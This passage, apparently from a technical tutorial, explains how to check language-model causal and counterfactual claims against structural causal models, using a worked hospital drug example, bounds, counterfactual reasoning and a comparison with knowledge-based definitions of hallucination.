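*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2006) proves that the three rules are sufficient for the standard problem, in which we have the graph and the joint distribution of the observed variables. In that problem, an effect is identifiable only if some sequence of the rules leads to a formula for it.

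Kivva and colleagues showed that this fails when the data are split across separate tables. In their graph, W ← X ← U → Z → T, U is hidden, and the three tables cover X with Z, X with T, and Z with W. (These letters are unrelated to the drug.) They ask how W and T are associated, which is a level 1 question. The tables always determine the answer, but it cannot be derived using the rules.

The reason is visible in the special case where each variable is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The W–T correlation is then the X–T correlation times the Z–W correlation, divided by the X–Z correlation. When the X–Z correlation is zero, the W–T correlation is also zero, but the formula divides by zero. Kivva and colleagues proved that no single formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division works for every SCM with this graph, and the do-calculus can produce only formulas of that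 kind. A checker who combines tables from different studies therefore should not return "undetermined" just because the do-calculus finds no answer.

### When the records omit severity

Suppose the hospital never recorded severity. We still know that 58% of treated and 72% of untreated patients recovered and that half of the patients took the drug. But we can no longer block the back-door path, and the effect of the drug is not identifiable.

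We can still find limits for it. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out a method that Charles Manski published in 1990. Let Y₁ be a patient's outcome with the drug and Y₀ the outcome without it. Then:

P(Y₁ = 1) = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 1) × P(X = 1) + P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0) × P(X = 0)

The first product is 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29, because treated patients had the outcome that they would have if everyone took the drug. The second product contains an unknown, the share of untreated patients who would have recovered with the drug. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the product lies between 0 and 0.5. The same steps for Y₀ start from 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36. The results are:

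| | Lowest | Highest | True value in the drug example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery if everyone took the drug | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Recovery if no one took it | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Effect of the drug | −0.57 | +0.43 | +0.10 |

The effect can be anywhere from 0.29 − 0.86 = −0.57 to 0.79 − 0.36 = 0.43, so "the drug lowers recovery" and "the drug raises recovery" are both now undetermined. When the records included severity, "the drug lowers recovery" was a hallucination on either reading, but without severity it is one only on the broad reading. Some stronger claims are still contradicted, such as "the drug raises recovery by 50 percentage points".

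For outcomes coded 0 or 1, the range for the effect always has width 1 and includes zero. Any records of treatment and outcome fit an SCM in which the drug does nothing and hidden differences between patients explain the whole pattern. Such records alone therefore cannot support a claim that the drug helps or that it harms.

Information about price narrows the range because price affects recovery only through the drug and is unrelated to severity. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug must therefore be the same in the high-price and low-price groups. The limits for the two groups are 0.22 to 0.82 and 0.36 to 0.76, so the rate must lie between 0.36 and 0.76. The same reasoning puts the rate without the drug between 0.42 and 0.82, and the effect between −0.46 and +0.34, so the sign of the effect is still unknown. Economists call a variable like price an instrument, and *Instrumental Variables*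 (2014) notes that even with an instrument, the average effect often cannot be estimated exactly, however large the sample.

Assumptions can also narrow the range. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of assuming that a treatment harms nobody, which raises the lower limit to zero and leaves the upper limit unchanged. This assumption would contradict the claim "The drug lowers recovery."

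An assumption can also give the wrong sign for an effect. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) discusses the assumption that people who choose a treatment would do at least as well, on average, as those who don't, if both groups had the same treatment. Economists have used it to study how returning to school affects wages. Applied to the drug, it implies that at most 58% of patients would recover if everyone took it and at least 72% if no one did, which would support the claim "the drug lowers recovery". That claim is false. The assumption fails here because the patients who take this drug are mostly the sicker ones.

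Sometimes the exact effect is identifiable even with severity missing. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes a route that uses a step between cause and effect. Suppose the drug works only by helping patients sleep, severity has no effect on sleep, and the hospital recorded who slept well. Of the treated patients, 75% slept well, against 25% of the untreated. These recovery rates fit the original example:

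| | Slept well | Slept badly |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 63% | 43% |
| No drug | 87% | 67% |

No back-door path is open between the drug and sleep, so the 75% and 25% need no adjustment. There is an open one between sleep and recovery, through drug-taking and severity, but adjusting for drug-taking blocks it. Half of the patients took the drug, so good sleep gives a recovery rate of (63% + 87%) ÷ 2 = 75% and bad sleep gives (43% + 67%) ÷ 2 = 55%. If everyone took the drug, 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 55% = 70% would recover. If no one did, 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 55% = 60% would. We get the same figures as before without knowing how ill anyone was.

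### Wording that fits both levels

A checker has to decide whether a sentence is about association or causation before any of these calculations can help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, had language models write headlines for research abstracts about spurious correlations, then sorted the headlines by their wording. They counted "linked to", "associated with" and "predictor" as correlational, and "increase", "lead to" and "effect on" as causal. They put causal wording with "may" or "might" in a separate category. Agreement among the three people who did the sorting was high, at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

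By this list, "the drug is linked to lower recovery" is a supported level 1 claim, while "the drug leads to lower recovery" is a contradicted level 2 claim. "The drug may lower recovery" is correct if the records don't include severity and false if they do.

But a word list can't classify every claim. One headline in the study asked whether UFOs were driving innovation and then reported a "surprising link" between sightings and patents. The question asserts nothing and the link is only a correlation, but many readers will infer a causal claim. Context sometimes shows that a claim is causal. In "the drug is linked to lower recovery, so doctors should stop prescribing it", the first half is a reason for the second only if "linked to" is causal, so the checker should evaluate the first half at level 2.

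Too much caution also produces false claims. The claim "There is no link between the drug and lower recovery, because severity explains the difference" is false, because the association exists even if severity explains it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* calls this error a "skepticism trap". In its tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid associational claims.

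### Reversed direction

Association has no direction. If treated patients recover less often, then patients who recover are less often treated, and both sentences are supported. The two conditional probabilities differ, however. Of the patients who recovered, 45% had taken the drug (290 of 650), so "58% of the patients who recovered had taken the drug" is contradicted. The 58% is P(Y = 1 | X = 1), not P(X = 1 | Y = 1).

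At level 2, the direction of an arrow can change whether a claim is supported. Suppose the 1,000 records are the same, but Z is high blood pressure measured after treatment instead of severity measured before it. The drug now affects Z, so the arrow between them becomes X → Z. No arrow points into X, so there is no back-door path and nothing to adjust for. The recovery rate is 58% if everyone takes the drug and 72% if no one does, which now supports the claim "The drug lowers recovery."

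Pearl points out that graphs like these two are observationally equivalent, meaning that either can produce any table the other can. In simpler examples from Averin and colleagues, X → Z → Y, X ← Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y all imply the same single independence, so independence tests on observational data cannot distinguish them. The records clearly show an association between being sicker and getting the drug, but without a graph, "sicker patients are more likely to get the drug" is undetermined as a causal claim.

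Colliders are the exception, which is why data on price would help. If the drug affected Z, price would affect Z through the drug, so price and Z would normally be associated. In the records that include severity, price and Z are independent overall but associated among the treated. Assuming faithfulness, this pattern rules out the arrow X → Z.

### A claim that is true in one population and false in another

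"If everyone took the drug, 70% would recover" is true at the hospital in the example. Suppose the drug works the same way at a second hospital, but 80% of patients there are severely ill. The figure is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. The drug still adds 10 percentage points, so "the drug raises recovery" is supported at both hospitals. Associational claims can change even more because they also depend on how patients are assigned to treatment. At a hospital with the first one's patients but random assignment, 70% of treated and 60% of untreated patients recover, so "treated patients recover less often" is false there.

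An SCM includes the distribution of the noise, so it describes one population. A claim that names no population cannot be judged until the checker infers the population from context. If the context does not settle which population is meant, a separate verdict for each is more informative than "undetermined", since everything about both hospitals is known.

Pearl and Bareinboim studied when a result from one population carries over to another. In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict its result in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's age distribution, as we did for the second hospital.

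Their second example replaces age with language proficiency, which affects neither treatment nor outcome but varies with age. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles and learn languages earlier, the original result applies unchanged. If the difference in proficiency reflects a difference in age, it may not. The same problem arises if we know only that our second hospital records 80% of its patients as severely ill. If its patients really are sicker, the figure is 58%. If they are like those at the first hospital and the staff use the label more freely, it is 70%. A checker who doesn't know why the records differ has to treat both figures as undetermined.

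### A true effect and an invalid argument

Suppose a language model writes, "The drug raises recovery, because treated patients recover more often than untreated ones." The conclusion is supported, but the reason is false, since 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated patients. Checking each claim separately catches this error.

The mistake in "More than half of treated patients recovered, which shows that the drug works" is harder to catch because both halves are supported. The mistake is in "which shows that", which we can treat as a separate claim that the conclusion holds in every SCM in which the reason holds. To test this claim, we use the reason alone as the reference model. In many SCMs in which more than half of treated patients recover, the drug does nothing or does harm. The conclusion is therefore undetermined relative to the reason, and the claim that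 one shows the other is false. If the text just puts the two sentences side by side, it contains no hallucination.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Chang, 2026) studies a related error called "rung collapse", which means answering a question on one level with reasoning from a lower one. In Chang's example, packages fall from 70% of red shelves, but only because red shelves stand near a busy loading dock. If a shelf elsewhere were painted red, the rate would be 10%. The same mistake gives 58% instead of 70% for the drug. In a randomised trial, however, P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are equal, so the faulty reasoning gives the right number. That number passes a check against an SCM, although the same reasoning would fail on ordinary hospital records.

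The *Diagnosing and Mitigating* paper adds a check of the reasoning itself. Its judge does not have the right answers and tests only whether a language model's final answer follows from its written derivation. The judge would reject an output that correctly explains that severity confounds the comparison but then endorses the comparison. Consistent reasoning from a false premise still passes, so we need to compare the premise with a reference model to catch the error.

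## Counterfactual claims

Suppose a severely ill patient took the drug and recovered, and a language model writes, "There is a 20% chance that she would have stayed ill without it." In the drug example, 60% of severely ill patients stay ill if they don't take the drug. That figure isn't enough to check the claim, because this patient's recovery is evidence about her noise term U, which also affects how she would have done without the drug.

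### Abduction, action and prediction

In a complete SCM, we can evaluate the claim in three steps. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give them their usual names:

1. **Abduction.** Use what happened to update the distribution of the noise. The patient is severely ill, so Uz is below 0.5. She took the drug, so Ux is below 0.8. She recovered on it, so U is below 0.5. Before we knew this, U could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and now it is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.
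2. **Action.** Replace the equation for X with X ← 0 and leave the other equations alone.
3. **Prediction.** Run the altered model with the updated noise. Uz is the same as before, so she is still severely ill. Without the drug, she recovers if U is below 0.4. That has probability 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, so the probability that she stays ill is 0.2.

The SCM therefore supports the claim. The quantity P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1) is called the probability of necessity, the probability that the drug was necessary for the recovery. Here we also condition on Z = 1. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that an untreated patient who stayed ill would have recovered with the drug. For severely ill patients, it is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17.

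If we skipped abduction, we would get 60%, which is the correct level 2 answer for severely ill patients in general. But the claim "There is a 60% chance that she would have stayed ill without it" is about this particular patient, and it contradicts the SCM.

How much we learn from abduction depends on the equations. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) proves that the counterfactual outcome is fixed if the noise can be worked out exactly from the cause and the effect. Suppose a model gives the length of an illness in days as 12 − 3X + U. A treated patient (X = 1) who was ill for 10 days must have U = 1, so she would have been ill for 13 days without the drug. A yes-or-no outcome such as recovery only narrows U to a range.

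### A second SCM that fits the same facts

The original SCM has one noise term for recovery, so a patient who recovers easily without the drug also recovers easily with it. We can build a second SCM with two independent noise terms, U₁ and U₀, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The equations for severity and treatment stay the same, and the new equation for recovery is:

- Y ← 1 if X = 1 and U₁ is below p(1, Z), or if X = 0 and U₀ is below p(0, Z), and 0 otherwise

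As before, 50% of severely ill patients recover with the drug and 40% without it, and the rates for mildly ill patients are also unchanged. The two SCMs therefore produce the same records. No trial, however large, could distinguish them either, because the result of any intervention depends only on how common severe illness is, how often each group takes the drug, and the four recovery rates.

For the patient who recovered, abduction now shows that U₁ is below 0.5 but gives no information about U₀. Her outcome without the drug depends only on U₀, so the chance that she would have stayed ill is 60%. The first SCM supports the claim that this chance is 20%, and the second contradicts it.

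### The range that the data allow

If the reference model consists of the causal graph and the data, both SCMs and many others fit it. To find the range of possible answers, we can sort severely ill patients by whether they would recover with the drug and whether they would recover without it. The third SCM in this table again has a single noise term, but untreated patients recover if 1 − U is below p(0, Z). The values of U most favorable to recovery with the drug are therefore the least favorable to recovery without it.

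| Severely ill patients | One noise term | Separate noise terms | Reversed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Recover only with the drug | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Recover only without the drug | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Stay ill either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that a treated patient who recovered would have stayed ill without the drug | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

In each column, the first two rows add up to 50%, the recovery rate with the drug. The first and third add up to 40%, the rate without it. The share who recover only with the drug is therefore 10 percentage points larger than the share who recover only without it. The former is at least 10%, because the latter can't be negative, and at most 50%, because only 50% recover with the drug. Dividing these bounds by 50% gives a probability of necessity between 0.2 and 1.

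*Probabilities of Causation* gives the general formula. Let r₁ and r₀ be the recovery rates with and without the drug in a group where nothing affects both treatment and recovery. Then:

max(0, r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) ÷ r₁

These limits are sharp, meaning we can't narrow them without further information. For our patient, they leave "a 20% chance" and "a 60% chance" undetermined and contradict "a 10% chance".

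Other counterfactual claims are supported even though we don't know the equations. For mildly ill patients, the formula gives a range of only 0.11 to 0.22, so the claim "a mildly ill patient who recovered on the drug would probably have recovered without it" is true in every SCM that fits. We can also calculate exactly what share of treated patients would have recovered without the drug. Of these patients, 20% are mildly ill and 80% severely ill, so the share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%, compared with the 58% who did recover. We can do this because we condition on treatment but not on the outcome, and among equally ill patients, whether they took the drug is independent of whether they would have recovered without it.

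If the hospital never recorded severity, the probability of necessity could be anywhere between 0 and 1 given its records alone. A randomised trial of the same population doesn't narrow that range by itself for a patient whose own doctor chose the treatment, but combining the trial with the records does. In the trial, 60% of untreated patients recover, so 400 of the 1,000 patients in the records would stay ill if no one took the drug. The records show that 140 of these are untreated patients who did stay ill, so the other 260 must be treated patients. Since 210 treated patients stayed ill, between 50 and 260 of the 260 are among the 290 treated patients who recovered. The probability of necessity for a treated patient who recovered is therefore between 0.17 and 0.90.

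### Monotonicity

The range of 0.2 to 1 narrows to a single number if we assume monotonicity, which means that no patient would recover without the drug but stay ill with it. The third row of the table is then zero, so 10% of severely ill patients recover only with the drug, and the probability of necessity is 0.2. The original SCM satisfies monotonicity because the drug raises the cut-off for U in both groups.

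When monotonicity holds and nothing confounds the comparison, the probability of necessity is 1 − r₀/r₁. Epidemiologists call this the excess risk ratio, and many use it as the share of cases that an exposure caused. Without monotonicity, the ratio is only a lower bound on the probability of necessity.

The distinction matters in court, where a plaintiff may have to show that an exposure "more probably than not" caused an injury. If the exposure more than doubles the risk, the excess risk ratio is above 0.5, and so is the probability of necessity, with or without monotonicity. A smaller increase doesn't show that the probability of necessity is below 0.5. For example, the drug raises the recovery rate of severely ill patients by a factor of only 1.25, but the claim "she probably recovered because of the drug" is undetermined given the graph and the data. If we add monotonicity to the reference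 model, the claim is contradicted.

Monotonicity concerns pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together. Data can sometimes refute it, but in this example they can neither refute nor confirm it. Anyone who includes it in a reference model therefore needs a reason from outside the data, such as knowledge of how the drug works.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two SCMs for the drug are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues call two SCMs equivalent at a level if exactly the same claims at that level are true in both. Level 3 collapses to level 2 for an SCM if every SCM equivalent to it at level 2 is also equivalent to it at level 3. Experiments could then, in principle, answer every counterfactual question. By the causal hierarchy theorem, the SCMs for which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero. A line drawn on a square has measure zero in the same sense, because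 a point chosen at random from the square has probability zero of landing on it. The theorem covers SCMs with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no feedback loops.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the part about levels 2 and 3 by showing how to change an SCM's counterfactuals without changing the result of any intervention. In the drug example, we can take some severely ill patients who recover either way and an equal number who stay ill either way, then swap the outcomes they would have without the drug. The first group now recovers only with the drug, and the second only without it. The overall recovery rates stay the same, but the probability of necessity rises. Swapping 20% of patients from each group turns the first column of the table into the second.

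Exceptions occur when there is nothing to swap. If the drug cured every severely ill patient, nobody would stay ill both with and without the drug, and the upper and lower limits would both be 0.6. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that level 3 also collapses for any fully deterministic SCM, such as the gas grill.

Even so, the lower levels can settle some counterfactual claims, like the 48% above. The theorem also affects how we can defend an assumption. *A Topological Perspective* points out that researchers sometimes justify an assumption by arguing that it rules out only a negligible set of models. That is the usual defence of faithfulness, but it doesn't work for monotonicity, which requires a probability to be exactly zero and so rules out almost every SCM.

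### Counterfactual claims that conflict

Suppose an output contains both "there is a 20% chance that she would have stayed ill without the drug" and "the drug harms 20% of severely ill patients", where "harms" means that these patients would recover only without it. The graph and the data do not determine whether either claim is true. The first is true in the SCM with one noise term, and the second is true in the SCM with separate noise terms.

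The two claims can't both be true. Let h be the share of severely ill patients whom the drug harms. The share who recover only with the drug is then 0.1 + h, so the probability of necessity is (0.1 + h) ÷ 0.5. This equals 0.2 only if h is zero, meaning the drug harms no severely ill patient. If h is 0.2, the probability of necessity is 0.6. The output therefore contains a hallucination even on the strict reading.

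A program can find such conflicts. *Probabilities of Causation* derives its limits by linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under a set of linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of patients of each type, and the constraints come from the data. To check several claims together, we can add each one as a constraint and see whether any set of shares satisfies all the constraints.

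### Grading a set of counterfactual answers

González and Nori define a measure for a whole set of answers. Suppose we draw cases from an SCM and ask a language model what Y would have been with X set to x. The language model is β-counterfactual consistent with the SCM if

P(the language model's answer ≠ Yₓ) ≤ β

A β of 0.05, for example, allows it to be wrong in up to 5% of cases.

A 2024 study tested three older language models, GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on small mathematical problems. In one problem, the cause was whether a number was divisible by 3 and the effect was whether it was divisible by 6. A counterfactual prompt asked the model to imagine that a number had 3 as a prime factor and kept all its other factors. GPT-3.5-turbo answered the direct questions almost perfectly, but its error rate on the counterfactual questions was over 25%.

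González and Nori also used the answers to estimate the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency for the numbers from 1 to 400. The true values were 1 and 0.50, and GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 and 0.505. This was the only case among the three main problems in which a language model's estimates overlapped with the true values. Some other estimates were negative, which is impossible for a probability. The formula for the probability of necessity subtracts a rate based on counterfactual answers from one based on direct answers. A negative result means no SCM satisfying monotonicity could produce both sets of answers, so it is a sign of joint inconsistency.

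Even a low error rate in counterfactual answers can distort the estimated probability of necessity. When González and Nori changed a random 5% of the correct answers, the estimate fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9.

These tests have two problems. First, the formula assumes monotonicity, which fails in the problem about whether the sum of three whole numbers is even. Changing one of the numbers from even to odd always changes the answer, so the true probability of necessity is 1, but the formula gives 0. Second, the prompts state the numbers, so the language model doesn't need to infer any noise, and the tests don't measure abduction. Miller and colleagues tested abduction directly by training small networks on sequences of examples from equations of the form y = βx + u. To predict a counterfactual y, a network had to work out u from an earlier example and reuse it. The networks learned to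 do this, and the GPT-2 design had the lowest error, but the task used numbers, not text.

### Two causes that would each have been enough

Suppose a patient with an infection takes two antibiotics, A and B, and recovers. The equation for recovery is Y ← 1 if A = 1 or B = 1, and 0 otherwise. "Without A, she would have stayed ill" is false because B would have cured her, and the same claim about B is false because A would have cured her. "Without either, she would have stayed ill" is true. "A cured her" is harder to judge. If this means that she would have stayed ill without A, then neither drug cured her, although she recovered only because she took them.

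*CausalT5k* calls this structure overdetermination and includes it among the cases where simple associative reasoning fails. The full equations settle the "would have" claims, but whether A cured her depends on what "cured" means. A checker therefore shouldn't automatically translate "A caused Y" into "without A, Y would not have happened". Timing can matter too, since most people would say that A cured her if it cleared the infection before B began to work. A model with only the variables A, B and Y can't represent timing, so a claim about which drug worked first is out of scope.

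### Reasoning back to earlier causes

Doctors in the drug example usually give the drug to severely ill patients. Someone might therefore say, "If she hadn't taken the drug, she would have been only mildly ill." This is false by the three steps above, because setting X doesn't change severity. But the speaker may be reasoning backwards, from her not taking the drug to what would have led to that. Philosophers call a claim meant this way a backtracking counterfactual.

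Von Kügelgen and colleagues give a formal account of this reading. Instead of replacing an equation, they keep all the equations and change the noise, preferring small changes. Suppose our patient has Uz = 0.3, Ux = 0.6 and U = 0.45. If we set X to 0, she stays ill, because 0.45 is not below 0.4. On the backtracking reading, there are two ways to get X = 0:

- Raise Ux from 0.6 to 0.8. She is still severely ill but doesn't take the drug, and she stays ill.
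- Raise Uz from 0.3 to 0.5. She is now mildly ill, so she doesn't take the drug, and she recovers.

Both changes have size 0.2, so we can't choose between them by preferring the smaller one. To judge a backtracking claim, we need a rule for comparing changes in the noise, and an SCM doesn't include one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave the choice of rule open because it depends on the purpose.

Both readings are legitimate. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people switched between the two depending on context, and they quote the philosopher James Woodward's view that the two kinds of counterfactual have "different truth conditions". *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that a definition of causation based on possible states of the world can cover both, depending on whether the background conditions are allowed to change. For claims about what a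 drug did, setting the variable is the sensible default. Phrases such as "she would have had to be" or "that would have meant" suggest backtracking, which is common in diagnosis.

Even when we set the variable, we have to decide what stays the same. *Position* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) asks how long a friend's headache would have lasted if she had taken a larger dose of aspirin. If the noise represents her weight and age, it should be the same in the imagined case. If it represents slight differences between tablets, there is little reason to keep it, because she would have taken a different tablet. The standard definition keeps all the noise. If U in the drug example represented chance drawn anew in the imagined case instead of the patient's constitution, her recovery would be no evidence of how she would have done untreated, and the answer would be 0.6 even with one noise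 term. The reference model should therefore state what its noise represents.

### Claims that no trial could settle

Some critics, including the statistician Philip Dawid, object to claims about pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together. For example, we can never see how the same patient does both with and without a drug, so no observation can directly refute a claim about the pair. *Probabilities of Causation* replies that such a pair has a well-defined joint probability in any SCM, since both outcomes depend on the same noise. This gives the claim a definite meaning in each SCM, but the practical part of the objection remains because we still don't know which SCM is true.

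Not every "would have" claim should count as a hallucination, because the graph and the data support some of them, such as the claim that a mildly ill patient would probably have recovered anyway. They contradict others. The dispute is about claims that fall between the limits the graph and the data place on a probability, such as "there is a 60% chance that she would have stayed ill without the drug".

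The chance that later evidence may prove an undetermined claim right is a weaker reason for leniency here, because no further trial of the drug could narrow the range. On the strict reading, a language model could give any figure from 20% to 100% without being marked wrong. The broad reading is therefore more suitable for an exact figure stated as fact. A writer can avoid the problem by stating the assumption. For example, the graph and the data alone support the claim "If the drug never harms anyone, there is a 20% chance that she would have stayed ill without it."

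Data on other variables could still settle the question. Suppose half of severely ill patients carry a certain gene. All carriers recover with the drug and 80% recover without it, while non-carriers never recover. The overall recovery rates are still 50% with the drug and 40% without it, but a patient who recovered with the drug must be a carrier, so the chance that they would not have recovered without it is exactly 0.2. Suppose instead that all carriers recover with the drug and 20% without it, while no non-carriers recover with the drug and 60% do without it. The overall rates are the same, but the chance is now 0.8. A verdict of "undetermined" should therefore name the variables it is based on, because data on another variable, such as the gene, could change it.

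## How this differs from hallucination judged against knowledge

Most research on hallucination checks a language model's output against written knowledge, such as a document, the training data or an encyclopedia. An SCM can contradict all of these sources, and it cannot be used to check many of the false statements they would reveal.

### Sources, training data and facts

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues compared one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles they were based on. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the article, and extrinsic if it adds something that a reader could not infer from the article. One program's summary included the phrase "former London mayor" for Sadiq Khan, which was intrinsic because the article mentioned him only as a likely candidate. Another program changed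 Zac Goldsmith's first name to Nigel, which was extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article.

An extrinsic hallucination can be true. The same article never gives the year of the election, but one summary correctly added "2016". Although over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were wrong, Maynez and colleagues accept additions that background knowledge supports.

Language models often answer without any document, which leaves the word "source" unclear. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore redefines an intrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the prompt, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data. It treats factuality, meaning agreement with the world, separately. Suppose a language model trained on text up to September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This has been false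 since the 2024 Paris games, but *HalluLens* doesn't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Now suppose a prompt contains a document that places the 2024 games on Mars, and the language model, asked what the document says, answers "Paris". This answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, even though the games did take place in Paris.

*Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead follows a common convention that separates "faithfulness" hallucinations, which deviate from the user's input, from "factuality" hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts. By that convention, the answer "Tokyo" is a hallucination.

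### A function that is always right

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, replace documents and facts with a function f that gives the only correct output, f(s), for every input s. Let h⁽ⁱ⁾ be a language model after i training examples. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage i, there is some input s for which

h⁽ⁱ⁾(s) ≠ f(s)

"Hallucination is Inevitable" proves that every language model hallucinates with respect to some function f, where f gives the correct output for each input. The proof lists all the training stages of the language model (or of a whole set of them) as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then chooses f so that f(s₀) differs from h₀(s₀), f(s₁) differs from h₁(s₁), and so on, which makes each stage wrong about at least one input. A variant of the proof makes each stage wrong about infinitely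 many inputs.

A complete SCM can serve as f for questions about its domain. For "What percentage of patients would recover if everyone took the drug?", f(s) is 70. With a partial model, f would also need to return "undetermined" for some questions. The theorem doesn't imply that language models must make mistakes about the drug, because Xu and colleagues build f to disagree with the language models on their list. In the drug example, the equations are fixed in advance, and a short program can calculate the answers from them.

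OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a language model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is compatible with the theorem because Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it happens to be f(s).

### Errors and guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Hallucinations are the errors that are plausible falsehoods. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

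Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, in which a language model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that producing valid outputs is at least as hard as recognising them:

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassifying outputs as valid or not) − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid outputs and errors, and δ measures the language model's miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so telling a right one from a wrong one is close to guesswork unless the training data contain it. There are also 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V| ÷ |E| is tiny and the bound is high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to answer at least 20% of questions about birthdays wrongly.

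The set E can be any set of plausible outputs, so it could consist of those that contradict an SCM, but the bound would often be useless. If the only possible outputs are "the drug raises recovery" and "the drug lowers recovery", then |V| ÷ |E| is 1. The bound subtracts this ratio, so it no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues cover questions with few wrong answers in separate theorems.

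The other part of their explanation carries over more easily. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a language model scores higher by always guessing than by admitting uncertainty. A yes-or-no test of causal claims rewards guessing in the same way. But while somebody else could look up a birthday the model doesn't know, the graph and the data leave some causal questions open. The correct answer to such a question is "the data do not settle this", and a test can award a point for it, as *CausalT5k* does with its "conditional" label.

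### Where the verdicts come apart

An SCM does not cover most invented facts. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is wrong. No variable in the drug example concerns dissertations, so the claim is out of scope.

A language model can invent a citation for a correct causal claim. Suppose it writes, "A trial in Lyon found that the drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points". The drug does have that effect, but no such trial took place. A checker with only the SCM would find no error, because the effect is correct and the SCM does not cover which trials took place. A search of the medical literature would show that the trial was invented.

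Conversely, a language model can draw a wrong causal conclusion from accurate figures. Suppose a hospital report gives recovery rates of 58% for treated patients and 72% for untreated patients but omits severity. The language model summarises it as "Treated patients recovered less often, at 58% against 72%, so the drug lowers recovery." Both percentages match the report, so a checker who compares only figures would pass the sentence. But the conclusion contradicts the drug example, in which the drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points.

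A stricter source check would catch this. Maynez and colleagues exempt only what a reader can infer from the document, and nobody can infer the drug's effect from these two percentages. But to see that, the checker has to know that the same percentages fit a drug that helps, harms or does nothing, and the report doesn't contain that causal knowledge. The strict check would also show only that the conclusion is unsupported, and showing that it is false requires the SCM.

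A better summary would show what *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls causal caution. It would say that the percentages are not enough to establish an effect, name a specific reason, such as doctors giving the drug to sicker patients, and suggest a way to test for one, such as a randomised trial.

Now suppose that the report itself makes the mistake and concludes that the drug lowers recovery. The two checks then give these verdicts:

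| Output | Against the report | Against the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| "72% of treated patients recovered" | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| "The drug lowers recovery" | Supported | Contradicted |
| "The drug raises recovery" | Contradicted | Supported |
| "Treated patients are more often severely ill" | Absent | Supported |
| "The hospital opened in 1962" | Absent | Out of scope |

The second output is a faithful summary of a mistaken study. The third corrects the study, which makes it an intrinsic hallucination, like the answer "Paris" to the question about the document. A writer can avoid the conflict by attributing the claim. "The report concludes that the drug lowers recovery" is a true claim about the report, not about the drug.

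Bang and colleagues don't count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. So if the training data includes the mistaken report, "the drug lowers recovery" is not a hallucination under their definition, even when the report isn't in the prompt. This exemption makes sense for their purpose, which is to measure how well a language model keeps to what it has learned, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether to prescribe the drug.

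In principle, a check against the facts of the world would agree with a correct SCM, since whether a drug works is a fact about the world. The question is how a checker could find out whether the drug works.

### Why looking facts up is not enough

The usual way to check a fact is to look it up. The argument that this cannot settle causal claims has three premises:

1. The verdict of a lookup depends only on what the records contain.
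2. The records contain only observations, such as who took the drug and who recovered.
3. Two SCMs can produce the same observations and disagree about what an action would do.

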